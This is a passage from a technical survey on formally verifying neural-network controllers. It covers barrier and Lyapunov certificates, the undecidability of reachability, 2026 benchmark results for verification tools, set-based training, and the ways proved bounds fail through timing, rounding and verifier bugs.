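- B(x) < 0 at every unsafe state, and
- the loop cannot move from a state with B ≥ 0 to one with B < 0.

When time moves in steps, the third condition is simply that B(x′) ≥ 0 whenever B(x) ≥ 0. For continuous motion, Li and colleagues use the condition

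∇B(x) · f(x, π(x)) ≥ −αB(x), wherever B(x) ≥ 0

for some α > 0. The left-hand side is the rate at which B changes along a run. B may fall, but it has to fall more and more slowly as it approaches zero, and at zero it cannot fall at all. The set of states with B ≥ 0 over-approximates everything the loop can reach, at any time.

The car heading for a wall has a simple barrier function. If the brakes always provide at least 5 m/s², the car needs v²/10 metres to stop from speed v, so take

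B = d − v²/10

where d is the distance to the wall in metres. When the car brakes at a ≥ 5, B changes at a rate of v(a/5 − 1), which is never negative. When it holds its speed, B falls at a rate of v. With α = 1 per second, a policy can therefore hold its speed while v ≤ B but has to brake when v is greater. At 20 m/s, this means braking from 60 m away. The single inequality covers every speed and distance and any length of time, without a grid.

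The example also shows how a barrier function can guide the design of a policy. If the policy is not yet fixed, the inequality only has to hold for some permitted command in each state, and B is then called a *control barrier function*. When the plant responds linearly to the command, as many mechanical systems do, Li and colleagues need to check only the extreme commands, such as full braking and full acceleration, because a linear function always takes its largest value at one of them.

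### Lyapunov functions

A barrier function keeps the state away from danger but does not show that it ever gets anywhere. A *Lyapunov function* E shows that the state approaches a target x*, such as a drone hovering at a fixed point. It works like a store of energy that the loop keeps draining: E is zero at x*, positive everywhere else, and satisfies

E(x′) ≤ (1 − κ) E(x)

for some κ between 0 and 1. After t steps, E is at most (1 − κ)ᵗ times its starting value. For the halving loop, E = |x| satisfies this with κ = 0.5, which proves the convergence to zero that no equal grid of cells could establish.

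A Lyapunov function E can also prove safety. If E never increases, the set of states with E < ρ is invariant for any ρ, so the loop is safe if this set contains all the starts and no unsafe state. This set also lies inside the *region of attraction*, which contains all the starts from which the loop converges to the target.

In practice the inequality holds only in some region, and network verifiers work with boxes, whereas the set E < ρ is usually curved. Demanding that E fall throughout a surrounding box often fails even when the function is good enough. Li and colleagues instead have the verifier check that every state x in the box satisfies at least one of two conditions:

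- E(x) ≥ ρ, so that x lies outside the set and does not matter, or
- E(x′) ≤ (1 − κ)E(x), and x′ is still in the box.

A bound can still hold for unlimited time under bounded disturbances. If each disturbance can add at most ν to E, so that E(x′) ≤ (1 − κ)E(x) + ν, the state stays in the set E ≤ ρ as long as ν/κ ≤ ρ. For the halving loop with a disturbance of up to 0.1 at every step, ν/κ is 0.2, so the interval [−0.2, 0.2] is invariant, but the state need not converge to zero.

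The inequality is hard to prove near the target x*, because both sides are close to zero there and even slight looseness in the bounds can prevent a proof. For continuous motion, Li and colleagues leave out a small region around the target and prove that every run enters this region and stays there. *Region of Attraction Estimate Learning and Verification for Nonlinear Systems* (2025) describes the same limitation in earlier work on neural Lyapunov functions.

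Some papers close the gap with a separate argument. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) trains a network to hold an iron ball at a fixed height with a magnet, a problem with three state variables. The solver dReal verified the Lyapunov conditions over the chosen region, and the standard test for linear systems confirmed that the ball settles when it starts close to the target.

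### Learning a certificate and checking it

Barrier and Lyapunov functions are *certificates*. They are hard to find, but anyone can check one without knowing how it was found. People can find one by hand for a braking car, but rarely for a system with a neural network in its control loop.

The traditional automated approach is to search for a polynomial. A polynomial that equals a sum of squares can never be negative, and an optimizer can search for coefficients that put the required conditions in this form. But *Region of Attraction Estimate Learning and Verification for Nonlinear Systems* calls such methods computationally infeasible for systems with many variables or high-degree polynomials. They also do not apply directly to ReLU networks, which are not polynomials.

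Researchers now often make the certificate a neural network too. According to *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026), the usual procedure has two phases. Researchers first train the network to satisfy the conditions at sampled states, then use a verifier to check that the conditions hold everywhere. Some compress the network before verification to make the check easier.

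Training often adjusts the policy and the certificate together, because a small change in the policy may make a simple certificate possible. One common method is *counterexample-guided synthesis*. When the verifier or a gradient search finds a state that violates a condition, the training algorithm adds that state to its training data and continues. Li and colleagues warn that this method tends to need carefully chosen starting weights and can produce a pair of networks that satisfy the conditions but are hard to verify.

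One recommended method is *certified training*, which uses the verifier's own bounds. The algorithm covers the region with small boxes, and for each box α,β-CROWN computes a lower bound on the margin by which a condition holds. If the bound is negative, the algorithm tries to raise it by adjusting both networks with gradient steps. If that doesn't work, it splits the box. For a drone moving in a vertical plane, this produced a model that was five times faster to verify than one from counterexample-guided training.

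The design of the network can also satisfy some conditions automatically. For any network N and any ε > 0, the function

E(x) = |N(x) − N(x*)| + ε‖x − x*‖

is zero at the target and positive everywhere else, so the verifier needs to check only that E falls. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (2026) uses other architectures with the same property and verifies them with an extension of mixed-integer programming that allows squared terms. After training, it enlarges the certified region step by step beyond the original training region, without retraining.

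The final check is independent of the search, so candidate certificates can come from an unreliable source. *LLM2Cert* (2026) uses language models to write the certificates, then automated solvers and the proof checker Lean to verify them.

Verification is usually the bottleneck. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) notes that most methods for learned control barrier functions rely heavily on satisfiability solvers, whose running time can grow exponentially with network depth. Bound propagation on graphics processors has somewhat extended the range of what can be verified. One problem of this type is the small drone controller, for which only two tools in the 2026 verification competition proved any properties. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (November 2026) still leaves higher-dimensional systems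 to future work.

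## How large and complex a system can be handled today?

### Limits in principle

No algorithm can correctly decide in finite time, for every loop with a neural network controller, whether the loop will ever enter its unsafe set. Schilling and Zimmermann (2024), in *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems*, proved that the question is *undecidable* in this sense even for ReLU networks with only three inputs and three outputs. Researchers already knew that it is undecidable for sufficiently complicated plants with no controller. In Schilling and Zimmermann's proof, the plant simply takes the network's output as its next state, so the difficulty comes entirely from running the network repeatedly.

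The proof shows that such a loop can run any computer program. It uses a *two-counter machine*, a minimal computer that stores two whole numbers and the program line it is on. Each line contains one of four instructions:

- add one to a counter,
- subtract one from a counter, unless it is already zero,
- jump to a given line if a counter is zero,
- stop.

Given enough time, a two-counter machine can carry out any computation that an ordinary computer can. No algorithm can decide for every such machine whether it eventually stops.

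The loop's state consists of the line number and the two counters, and one pass through the network carries out one instruction. For each line ℓ, the network computes a signal a that is 1 if the machine is on that line and 0 otherwise:

p = ReLU(line − ℓ + 1)
q = ReLU(p − 1)
a = ReLU(p − 2q)

On line ℓ, p is 1 and q is 0, so a is 1. On earlier lines p is 0, and on later lines 2q is at least p, so a is 0 on every other line.

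To add one to a counter c, the network computes c + a. To subtract one, it computes ReLU(c − a), which cannot fall below zero. For a jump, ReLU(a − c) is 1 only if the machine is on line ℓ and the counter is zero, and the network uses this value to change the next line number. The network computes the blocks for all lines at once. Every block except the active one returns its input unchanged, so the last layer adds up the results and subtracts the extra copies of the input.

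In one simple program, line 0 adds one to the first counter, line 1 jumps back to line 0 if the second counter is zero, and line 2 stops the program. The loop passes through the states (0, 0, 0), (1, 1, 0), (0, 1, 0), (1, 2, 0) and so on, and clearly never reaches line 2. But another program could search the whole numbers for a counterexample to a mathematical conjecture and stop only if it found one. If the unsafe set is "the machine is on its last line", a tool that always returned the right verdict would settle every conjecture of this kind.

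The proof uses networks with six hidden layers and whole-number weights, in a loop with a single starting state. A network with one very wide hidden layer is also enough, but it needs seven passes per instruction.

Violations are easier to establish than safety. Schilling and Zimmermann also showed that if the plant consists of linear pieces, a computer can check exactly whether the loop can be in the unsafe set after one step, then after two, and so on. This search eventually detects any violation, but it never ends if the loop is safe. No other procedure can eventually confirm every safe loop, because running it alongside the search would decide every case, which is impossible. Invariant sets can still prove many loops safe, but any sound tool, including one that searches for invariant sets, must leave some safe loops unproved however long it runs.

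A fixed horizon removes this obstacle for loops made of linear pieces, because a run of T steps is then equivalent to one long network. But even a single pass through a ReLU network can be hard to analyze. Katz and colleagues proved that it is *NP-complete* to decide whether a network can map an input in one set to an output in another, when linear constraints describe both sets. Sälzer and Lange later repaired the proof's treatment of real numbers. A computer can quickly check a proposed solution to an NP-complete problem, but no known algorithm finds one quickly in every case.

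A network can be this hard to analyze because it can encode logical puzzles. If x, y and z are each 0 or 1, then

1 − ReLU(1 − x − y − z)

is 1 if at least one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise, so it computes "x or y or z". A further output can force x to be 0 or 1. For x between 0 and 1, ReLU(x − ½) + ReLU(½ − x) equals ½ only at the two ends. Asking whether the network can produce certain outputs then amounts to asking whether a logical formula has a solution.

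Both results concern the worst case over all networks, and developers do not train controllers to encode puzzles. The winner of the 2026 network verification competition settled 94% of the competition's questions, even though the problem is NP-complete. The limits of the methods for closed loops have to be judged by what the tools can do in practice.

### The 2026 competition

ARCH-COMP, the annual competition that includes the cruise control benchmark, offers the broadest comparison. In 2026, four tools attempted 12 benchmarks on the same server, which had a 64-core processor and about a terabyte of memory. The networks were small, and Sasaki and colleagues report that none had more than a thousand neurons, five hidden layers or 12 inputs. Verifiers that check a network on its own have handled one with 138 million parameters, at least when few of its inputs vary.

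The table gives the results for most of the benchmarks. It leaves out immrax, which was run on only some of them, using versions where the network reacts continuously.

| Benchmark | State variables | Control steps | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single pendulum | 2 | 20 | Verified, 4 s | Verified, 0.6 s | Verified, 4 s |
| TORA, ReLU controller | 4 | 20 | Verified, 9 s | Verified, 3 s | Verified, 66 s |
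| Unicycle | 4 | 50 | Verified, 8 s | Verified, 11 s | Verified, 7 s |
| Attitude control | 6 | 30 | Verified, 5 s | Verified, 3 s | Verified, 7 s |
| Airplane | 12 | 20 | Falsified, 7 s | Falsified, 6 s | Falsified, 2 s |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 50 | Verified, 33 s | Verified, 3,466 s | Unknown |
| Navigation, standard controller | 4 | 30 | Verified, 412 s | Verified, 135 s | Unknown |
| Navigation, robust controller | 4 | 30 | Verified, 2 s | Verified, 22 s | Verified, 8 s |
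| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 | Unknown | No result | Unknown |
| CartPole | 4 | 500 | Verified for a smaller starting set only, 227 s | Unknown | No result |

Between them, the tools settled 10 of the 12 benchmarks by finding either a proof or a real violation. Spacecraft docking and CartPole remain open.

The number of state variables is a poor guide to difficulty. Both open benchmarks have four, whereas CORA verified a system with 12 in half a minute. All three tools falsified the airplane controller within seconds, because falsification needs only one bad run and the number of variables hardly matters. JuliaReach found such a run by starting every variable at the top of its range, and the airplane broke its limits within seven control steps.

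Some results cover only part of the problem. In the aircraft collision-avoidance benchmark, the tools fixed a rule in advance for the pilot's acceleration, such as always choosing the middle value or always the one that brings the aircraft closer together, rather than considering every acceleration the pilot may choose. A violation found this way is real, because the pilot could follow the rule, but a proof covers only pilots who do. For one of the four initial climb rates, CORA and CROWN-Reach proved safety under both rules, but not for every mixture of choices.

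The competition also tests the tools under favourable conditions, since each team knows the benchmarks and tunes its own tool's settings. CORA's developers adjusted parameters for every problem, and JuliaReach's error tolerance ranged from 10⁻⁹ on the pendulums to 0.5 on docking. A developer with a new system would have to find suitable settings first. Sasaki and colleagues say the competition is not meant to rank the tools.

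Progress on these problems has slowed. The 2026 edition reused the previous year's benchmarks and hardware, and Sasaki and colleagues describe the verdicts of the four returning tools as "essentially unchanged". The main improvement was speed. After JuliaReach's developers rewrote some of its libraries, its time fell from 232 to 66 seconds for the TORA proof in the table and from 40 to 14 minutes for the double pendulum. The year before, Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues (2025), in *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*, also found results comparable to the previous edition's, with slightly shorter times for CORA and for NNV, a fifth tool that did not return in 2026.

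### CLIPPER's results in discrete time

CLIPPER, the method that puts the network and plant into one graph, was not entered in the competition. Akinwande and colleagues tested it on 12 problems from the 2025 benchmarks after converting them to discrete steps. At each step, the state changes by its current rate of change multiplied by the length of the step. They report that CLIPPER solved ten of the problems and CORA solved eight.

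However, the total includes four problems in which the requirement does not hold. For these, a tool counted as successful if it computed a reachable set at all. The number of true requirements that each tool proved is more relevant to a developer who wants a guarantee:

| Tool | Solved, out of 12 | True requirements proved, out of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| CLIPPER | 10 | 6 |
| CORA | 8 | 5 |
| immrax | 7 | 3 |
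| OvertPoly | 4 | 3 |
| OVERTVerify | 4 | 3 |
| CROWN-Reach | 4 | 1 |

CLIPPER's extra proof was for attitude control and took 3.5 seconds. CLIPPER was also much faster than the two tools based on mixed-integer programs. On Unicycle it took 79 seconds, compared with 66 minutes for OvertPoly and four and a half hours for OVERTVerify. CORA took only 13 seconds on Unicycle, and its final sets were the smallest on six of the 12 problems, compared with two for CLIPPER.

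The comparison may understate what CORA can do. CORA's results were inconclusive on the discrete versions of attitude control and the quadrotor, yet its developers verified the continuous versions in 5 and 33 seconds. Akinwande and colleagues attribute its failures on the larger systems to a set representation that needs more computation as the number of state variables and the size of the network grow. But the continuous versions have the same number of variables and the same size of network, so this can't be the whole explanation. Converting to discrete steps changes how the loop behaves, and the settings may also have mattered. No tool, including CLIPPER, solved the discrete quadrotor or docking problem.

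### What loose bounds cost

The quadrotor benchmark shows how much the quality of a bound can matter. In it, a network with three hidden layers of 64 neurons controls a four-rotor drone. The drone's three position coordinates and three velocities each start anywhere between −0.4 and 0.4, and its angles and rotation rates start at zero. It must settle at a height between 0.94 and 1.06 m within five seconds.

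CORA verified this in 33 seconds. CROWN-Reach had to split the starting set into 1,024 pieces and took 58 minutes, even though it analyzed them in parallel. JuliaReach could not verify the full problem, but in about 10 seconds it verified a version in which each of the six ranges is a hundredth as wide. That smaller starting set has a trillionth of the original volume, so if JuliaReach could handle no larger pieces, covering the full set one piece at a time would take about 300,000 years. Splitting can make up for moderately loose bounds, as it did for CROWN-Reach, but very loose bounds require too many pieces.

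In the docking benchmark, a spacecraft approaches another one and must slow down as it gets closer. For 40 seconds its speed in metres per second has to satisfy

speed ≤ 0.2 + 0.002054 × distance

where the distance is in metres. The equations of motion are linear, and the network has two hidden layers of 256 neurons. In simulations the spacecraft behaves well, but CORA's computed set "explodes over time", in the words of Sasaki and colleagues, and soon becomes too large to prove anything. So the controller may well be safe, but nobody has proved it.

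Sasaki and colleagues blame the requirement, which is the only nonlinear one in the competition. The requirement can't be the only cause, because CORA's set grows far beyond the simulated runs regardless of the requirement being checked. A small margin also makes the proof harder. In the least favourable case, the spacecraft starts 99 m away at 0.396 m/s, and the limit at that distance is 0.403 m/s, so even a slight overestimate of the speed crosses the limit almost at once. JuliaReach verified the requirement after halving the range of starting velocities, which raises this initial margin from 0.007 to 0.205 m/s.

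CartPole is hard for another reason. The controller moves a cart to balance a pole on top of it and issues a new command every 0.02 seconds, or 500 commands over the 10-second horizon, compared with 50 for cruise control. Sasaki and colleagues suggest that the frequent control steps make the bounds more conservative, since each step can add some error. If every step made the bound 1% too wide and the errors multiplied, the bound would be 64% too wide after 50 steps and about 145 times its correct width after 500.

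The requirement leaves little room for such errors. The cart's position and the pole's angle each start anywhere between −0.1 and 0.1, and from the eighth second onwards they must stay between −0.001 and 0.001. The computed set must therefore shrink to a hundredth of its original width in these directions. CORA met the requirement only with every starting range reduced to 40% of its width, which leaves less than 3% of the original volume.

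### Training a controller that is easier to verify

A developer who cannot verify a controller can try to train another that does the same job and is easier to verify. The competition's navigation task tests this idea with two controllers that differ only in their training. In the task, a robot starts near the point (3, 3) and has six seconds to reach a goal around the origin without touching a square obstacle. Both controllers have two hidden layers of 64 neurons, and the plant, starting set and requirement are the same.

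CORA took 412 seconds to verify the standard controller, with repeated splitting of the starting set, and 2.3 seconds to verify the robust one. CROWN-Reach used 640 pieces for the standard controller and 25 for the robust one, and JuliaReach could verify only the robust one. The weights a network learns can therefore change the verification time by a factor of nearly 200, so the network's size and the plant's complexity alone do not determine how hard the loop is to verify.

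The usual way to make a network robust is *adversarial training*, in which an algorithm searches for small changes to the input that harm the network's performance, and the network learns from these bad cases. The network often becomes much better at withstanding such attacks. But Koller, Ladner and Althoff (2024) point out in *Set-Based Training for Neural Network Verification* that it remains hard to verify, because the approximation errors in its bounds are still large.

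*Set-based training*, the method of Koller and colleagues, uses the bounds to train the network. Each training step takes a set of perturbed inputs, computes a zonotope that encloses all the possible outputs, and adjusts the network both to give the right answer and to make the zonotope smaller. Earlier methods, including the interval training of Gowal and colleagues, adjust the network using only the worst output within the bounds, whereas set-based training gives every point in the output set its own direction of improvement, towards the centre of the set. The aim is a network that a fast method can verify without splitting.

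*Training Verifiably Robust Agents Using Set-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wendl, Koller and colleagues, 2024) extended the method to reinforcement learning and used it to produce the robust navigation controller. The algorithm trains two networks: an *actor*, which is the policy, and a *critic*, which estimates the total future reward of an action. Each variable in the state that the actor observes may be wrong by up to ε. The algorithm encloses all the possible observations in a zonotope and passes it through the actor, which gives a set of possible actions. The robot carries out the action at the centre of this set.

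In the simpler of two versions, training moves the centre towards actions that the critic rates highly, as in ordinary reinforcement learning, and also reduces the width of the action set. The fuller version passes sets through the critic too. If the critic's output set has centre c and width d, and the target value is y, the critic's training loss is

½(c − y)² + (η/ε) ln d

where η controls how much weight the width receives. The first term rewards accuracy and the second rewards a narrow set. Without the first term, the network could simply ignore its input and always return the same output.

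A narrower set of actions makes the true reachable set smaller, because errors in the observed state change the robot's behaviour less. It also brings the over-approximation closer to the true set, because the methods for bounding a network lose less precision on narrow ranges.

To compare training methods, Wendl and colleagues computed a guaranteed lower bound on the total reward. In their tasks, the reward at each step is minus a weighted distance between the state s and the goal s*. Given the over-approximations Oₜ from CORA, the total reward is at least

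−Σ γᵗ × (maximum of w · |s − s*| over all s in Oₜ)

where w contains the weights and γ is a factor between 0 and 1 that makes later steps count less. This bound plays the same role as the upper bound U on harm, with the sign reversed.

Wendl and colleagues could verify agents trained with set-based training against errors up to nine times as large as for agents trained with the other methods. Adversarial training did not improve the guaranteed reward over standard training on any task tested, although agents trained this way did perform better under the kind of attack they had trained against. The low guaranteed reward of these agents might mean that other errors would harm their performance more, or only that the bounds on their behaviour are loose.

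There is good evidence that the benefit of set-based training carries over to tools other than CORA, even though CORA and the training method both use zonotopes and come from the same research group. Wendl and colleagues tried the navigation controllers in four tools, including some that do not rely on zonotopes. All four verified the robust controller, although NNV took 32 minutes, and only two verified the standard one. These results come from one pair of controllers on one task.

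The extra robustness can reduce performance. The simpler version of the method produces more cautious policies, which do best when errors in the observed state are large but can do worse than standard policies when errors are small or absent. In one task, a drone that moves only up and down reaches its target height more slowly. Wendl and colleagues could recover some of the lost performance by penalizing the width of both the critic's output and the action set.

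Training also takes longer. On three tasks, the simpler version took 1.6 to 1.9 times as long as standard training and the fuller version four to five times as long, with higher memory use. For controllers of this size, the extra time is small. On the navigation task, ten rounds of training took 4 seconds with the simpler version instead of 2, but this version cut CORA's running time by 400 seconds.

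Set-based training does not guarantee a safe controller, so the developer still has to verify the result, which is not yet possible for many common tasks. Researchers often test reinforcement learning on walking and hopping robots in a physics simulator called MuJoCo, but Wendl and colleagues note that existing reachability tools do not support such complex dynamics. When they trained a controller for Hopper, a one-legged robot in MuJoCo, they could therefore test it only with random noise and deliberate attacks.

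## When can a proved bound still be wrong?

A verifier proves a bound for equations that model the system, but the deployed system may not follow those equations. The verifier can also have bugs. Both problems have come up in the benchmarks described so far, and in several cases a small change to the model reversed the verdict.

### Timing and time steps

In the single pendulum benchmark, a motor has to push a leaning rod back towards upright. The rod starts 1 to 1.175 radians from vertical and may be falling outward at up to 0.2 radians per second. From 0.5 to 1 second after the start, its angle must stay between 0 and 1 radian. In the 2026 competition, CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach verified the controller, but immrax found a violation.

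The verdicts are compatible because the models differ. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach modelled a network that issues a command every 0.05 seconds, which the motor holds until the next one. immrax supports only networks that react continuously. Sasaki and colleagues report that, in the continuous version, a run from the upper corner of the starting box is still outside the limit after half a second. A real controller runs on a digital computer, so fixed intervals are probably the better model. But the proof assumes intervals of exactly 0.05 seconds, so it does not cover a computer that is sometimes late, and timing alone can break this requirement.

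Whether a requirement holds can also depend on how the plant model handles time. To test CLIPPER, Akinwande and colleagues converted the benchmarks to discrete time by holding each rate of change fixed during a step (Euler's method). They simulated sampled starting states and found that the pendulum requirement fails in this version, as do two of the three requirements for TORA, the cart with a rotating arm. Competition tools had verified all three TORA requirements in continuous time.

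For TORA, the cause is Euler's method, which adds energy to the cart's motion. A spring connects the cart to a wall, and apart from a weak push from the arm, the cart should swing back and forth without gaining or losing energy. Each Euler step of δ seconds instead multiplies the size of the swing by √(1 + δ²). The two failing versions use ten steps of half a second, so the swing roughly triples.

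Take a cart that starts in the middle of the starting box, at position −0.76 with velocity −0.44, and ignore the arm. The goal is a position between −0.1 and 0.2 with a velocity between −0.9 and −0.6:

| After 5 seconds | Position | Velocity |
|---|---|---|
| Exact motion | 0.21 | −0.85 |
| Ten Euler steps | 1.51 | −2.21 |

The exact motion ends right beside the goal, but the Euler version ends far from it. No controller can make up the difference, because the arm can change the cart's velocity by at most 0.05 per step.

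An analyst can extend a proof about discrete steps to continuous motion by adding a margin. During one step, the Euler approximation drifts from the true motion by at most Mδ²/2, where δ is the step length and M is the largest second derivative of the state during the step. With M = 0.9, a typical value for this cart, the margin is 0.11 for a 0.5-second step and 0.000045 for a 0.01-second step. Later steps can magnify these errors, so the analyst has to add the margin to the reachable set at every step.

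Akinwande and colleagues describe the remaining TORA requirement as using one-second steps. With those steps, a cart from the middle of the starting box reaches position −2.65 at the third step, outside the limit of −2, and the network's commands cannot affect its position that early. Yet they report that five tools, including CLIPPER, certified this version. The most likely explanation is that the experiments used shorter steps than the paper states. A developer relying on the result would have to check, because the proof applies only to the model the tool was given. In a similar discrepancy, the competition report's results table lists immrax as having falsified the attitude control benchmark, while the text reports a proof.

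### What other people do

A model also has to include the people around the system. One case in the competition's collision-avoidance benchmark starts with an aircraft descending at 22.5 feet per second towards another aircraft 129 to 133 feet below it. The two must stay more than 100 feet apart vertically for the next ten seconds. CORA and CROWN-Reach verified this case for a pilot who always picks the middle permitted acceleration, but found a violation for a pilot who always picks the one that brings the aircraft closer together.

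A difference of about 4% of gravity in how hard the pilot pulls up can change the verdict. Suppose the aircraft start 129 feet apart and the network immediately advises against descending, which permits upward accelerations of 8.05, 9.39 or 10.73 ft/s². With the middle value, the vertical gap shrinks to 102.8 feet and then grows again. With the lowest value, it shrinks to 97.7 feet.

It is safer to let the pilot's acceleration vary freely within a range, as Julian and Kochenderfer did. But someone still has to choose the range, and the proof does not cover a pilot who does the opposite of what the system advises.

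A "falsified" verdict can also mislead. In the case above, the aircraft are still 22 seconds from losing their horizontal separation when the vertical gap drops below 100 feet. The benchmark ignores horizontal distance, so this counts as a violation even though it would not be a near midair collision by the usual definition.

Specifications can also contain simple mistakes. Sasaki and colleagues give the climb and descent advisories in feet per second, but the original system uses feet per minute. An aircraft climbing at 1,500 feet per second would be flying faster than sound. A tool that used these units would model pilots who keep accelerating for the whole encounter, so its proof would not apply to real aircraft.

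### Rounding

Computers store most numbers with a fixed number of digits and round after each operation. Single precision, a common format for neural networks, represents every whole number exactly only up to 2²⁴ = 16,777,216. Adding 1 to that number returns the same number, so in single precision

(2²⁴ + 1) − 2²⁴ = 0

while double precision gives 1. The order of operations matters too, since (2²⁴ − 2²⁴) + 1 is 1 in either format. Processors often split a long sum into parts and add the parts in whatever order suits the hardware. *TAO* (2025) notes that the outputs of deployed networks can vary for this reason, and because software merges operations or schedules them differently.

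Most verifiers reason about exact real numbers. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that an attacker can exploit the difference. They used MIPVerify, a tool that encodes the network as a mixed-integer program, and two image classifiers. Their attack had three steps:

1. Take an image for which MIPVerify has proved that no small change alters the label, and darken it until the proof only just succeeds. The worst allowed change now leaves a margin about as small as the rounding error.
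2. Ask the verifier for the image that comes closest to breaking the property.
3. Add random changes of up to 0.0000002 per pixel to that image, and keep the changes that reduce the margin when the real network runs.

Researchers tested five implementations of the same network, running on CPUs and GPUs, with 32 images from each of two datasets. In 82 of the 320 attempts, they found an image that broke the proved property. Every implementation failed at least once on each dataset. One that used a fast method of computing convolutions, which has larger rounding errors than the others, accounted for 32 of the 82 failures.

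Looser bounds gave some protection. CROWN could not prove the property for any of the darkened handwritten digits, so it produced no false proofs for them. Jia and Rinard did get a false proof from CROWN too, but had to design a network to do it.

Interval arithmetic protects a verifier from its own rounding errors by rounding limits outwards. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) explains that the deployed network's output can still fall outside the proved bounds. For example, a verifier that computes (2²⁴ − 2²⁴) + 1 gets the interval [1, 1], which contains the exact answer. If the deployed network instead computes (2²⁴ + 1) − 2²⁴ in single precision, it gets 0, which lies outside the interval. The paper therefore distinguishes theoretical soundness, where the bounds contain the exact output, from practical soundness, where they contain every output the deployed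 network can produce.

To demonstrate the difference, they hid a sum like this one inside a digit classifier and connected it to neurons that change the predicted label. One version labelled 98.11% of test images correctly in double precision and 0.11% in single precision. Another version's accuracy depended on the order of additions. In PyTorch on a graphics processor, it labelled 0.11% of images correctly when it processed them one by one and 98.11% in batches of ten.

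Szász and colleagues tested ten verifier set-ups on these networks. All ten missed the change triggered by precision, and all ten missed the best hidden of three changes triggered by the order of additions. (That last change never took effect in any of the eight computing environments they tried, although it could in others.)

These networks are sabotaged, so the results matter most to a developer who receives a policy from somebody else. In an ordinary network, rounding usually changes the output very slightly, so it is unlikely to break a proof with metres to spare. The risk is greater when the policy picks the highest of several scores, as the collision-avoidance networks do. If two scores are nearly equal, a tiny rounding error can change the advice from "descend" to "climb".

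One of the two main ways to close the gap is to make the verifier follow the deployed calculation exactly. Szász and colleagues proved that interval bounds on sums are practically sound if the deployed computer always adds in the same order and the verifier uses that order with the same precision and rounding rule. The developer then loses some freedom to optimize the software and must redo the proof after moving to new hardware.

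The other way is to restrict the network's numbers so that rounding errors cannot change the result. Jia and Rinard suggest allowing only activations that are multiples of some number s₀ and weights that are multiples of s₁. Every exact sum of their products is then a multiple of s₀s₁. If the computer's error is always less than half that spacing, rounding to the nearest multiple recovers the exact answer on any machine. This restriction makes the network coarser, and there is less research on how to train such networks well.

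### Bugs in verifiers

A verifier can be unsound even when the method it implements is sound. Ladner and colleagues list the wrong answers and missing counterexamples of each tool in the 2026 verification competition. Agate, an early version of a new tool, had 955, NeuralSAT had 94 and nnenum had 58. The other ten tools had 14 or fewer.

Such a count includes only errors that somebody noticed. If one tool reports that a network is safe and no other tool finds a violation, the result is usually accepted. In 2023 the verifier Marabou reported every property in a benchmark of vision transformers as proved, and no competitor found a violation. The results later turned out to be unsound because of a problem with an external solver that Marabou used.

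Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, built networks with known violations. They picked a random point near the edge of the allowed region and trained the network to give the wrong label there, while training it to give the right label at every other point that a gradient search could find. They then attacked the finished network with much stronger searches and kept only the planted points that those searches missed. This left 206 hidden violations in 26 small networks, and any tool that declares one of these cases safe has a bug.

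α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and the 2023 version of Marabou all did so. On two of the networks, α,β-CROWN declared every case safe in at least one of its settings. Zhou and colleagues traced its errors to a wrong assumption about average pooling, an operation that replaces each patch of an image with its mean. The code assumed that neighbouring patches never overlap, and it gave wrong bounds without any warning when they did.

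The faulty code was in auto_LiRPA, a library that NeuralSAT also uses, so both tools had the same bug. The library's developers have since fixed it. CROWN-Reach and CLIPPER are also built on auto_LiRPA, although the small controllers in the competition don't use pooling. A developer who runs two verifiers to be safe should check that they don't share the code that computes the bounds.

Planted violations work best if the tools' developers cannot guess the answers, so Zhou and colleagues mixed them with an equal number of ordinary cases. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) describes a version in which every case had a violation, so a tool could have scored well on it by never declaring any case safe. Another benchmark in the 2026 competition turns 100 logical formulas into networks. Half of the formulas have a solution and half do not,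 so the benchmark can catch false alarms as well as false proofs.

Rounding makes it harder to say which answers are wrong. Suppose a network's output must stay below 1 and its true maximum is 0.99995. A tool is correct if it proves that the output stays below 1. But earlier competitions accepted violations within a small tolerance, so another tool could report the input that gives 0.99995 as a violation and also be judged correct. Under the 2026 rules, a tool that reports such an input still avoids a penalty if the input is within 0.0001 of a violation, but the input no longer counts against a tool that proved the property.

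### Checking the proof

Testing the verifier can reveal bugs but cannot rule them out. Alternatively, the verifier can output its proof so that a much simpler program can check it.

The network f(x) = ReLU(x) − 2 ReLU(x − ½) from the discussion of branch and bound shows how this works. Its output y never exceeds 0.5. Suppose a verifier claims that y cannot reach 0.6, and consider the case where both neurons are active. There x ≥ 0.5 and y = 1 − x, so a violation would have to satisfy

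x ≥ 0.5, y ≥ 0.6, x + y = 1

Adding the two inequalities gives x + y ≥ 1.1, which contradicts the equation. The proof for this case is just the instruction to add the two inequalities with weight 1 each.

The same idea works for any set of linear constraints Ax ≤ b. If no x satisfies them all, there is always a list of weights λ, none of them negative, for which

λᵀA = 0 and λᵀb < 0

The weighted sum of the constraints then reduces to "0 is at most a negative number", which is impossible. A large solver may take hours to find λ, but checking it takes only a few multiplications and additions. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) proves that checking time grows only in proportion to the number of nonzero entries in A and the length of the fractions involved.

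*Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) proposes storing these weights as exact fractions, so that the checker never rounds and nobody has to trust the solver. A branch-and-bound proof needs one such certificate for every case, and the checker must also confirm that the cases cover the whole input region. Hard properties can need thousands of cases, which makes the proofs long.

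*Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) suggests shortening proofs about a neural network by first replacing the network with a smaller one. One part of the proof then establishes the property for the small network, and the other shows that the small network's outputs include everything the original could produce.

Few tools can write such proofs today, and Ladner and colleagues say that requiring them in the competition is a longer-term goal. Checking a proof removes the risk of solver errors, but the proof still applies to the network in exact arithmetic, which differs from the arithmetic used in deployment.

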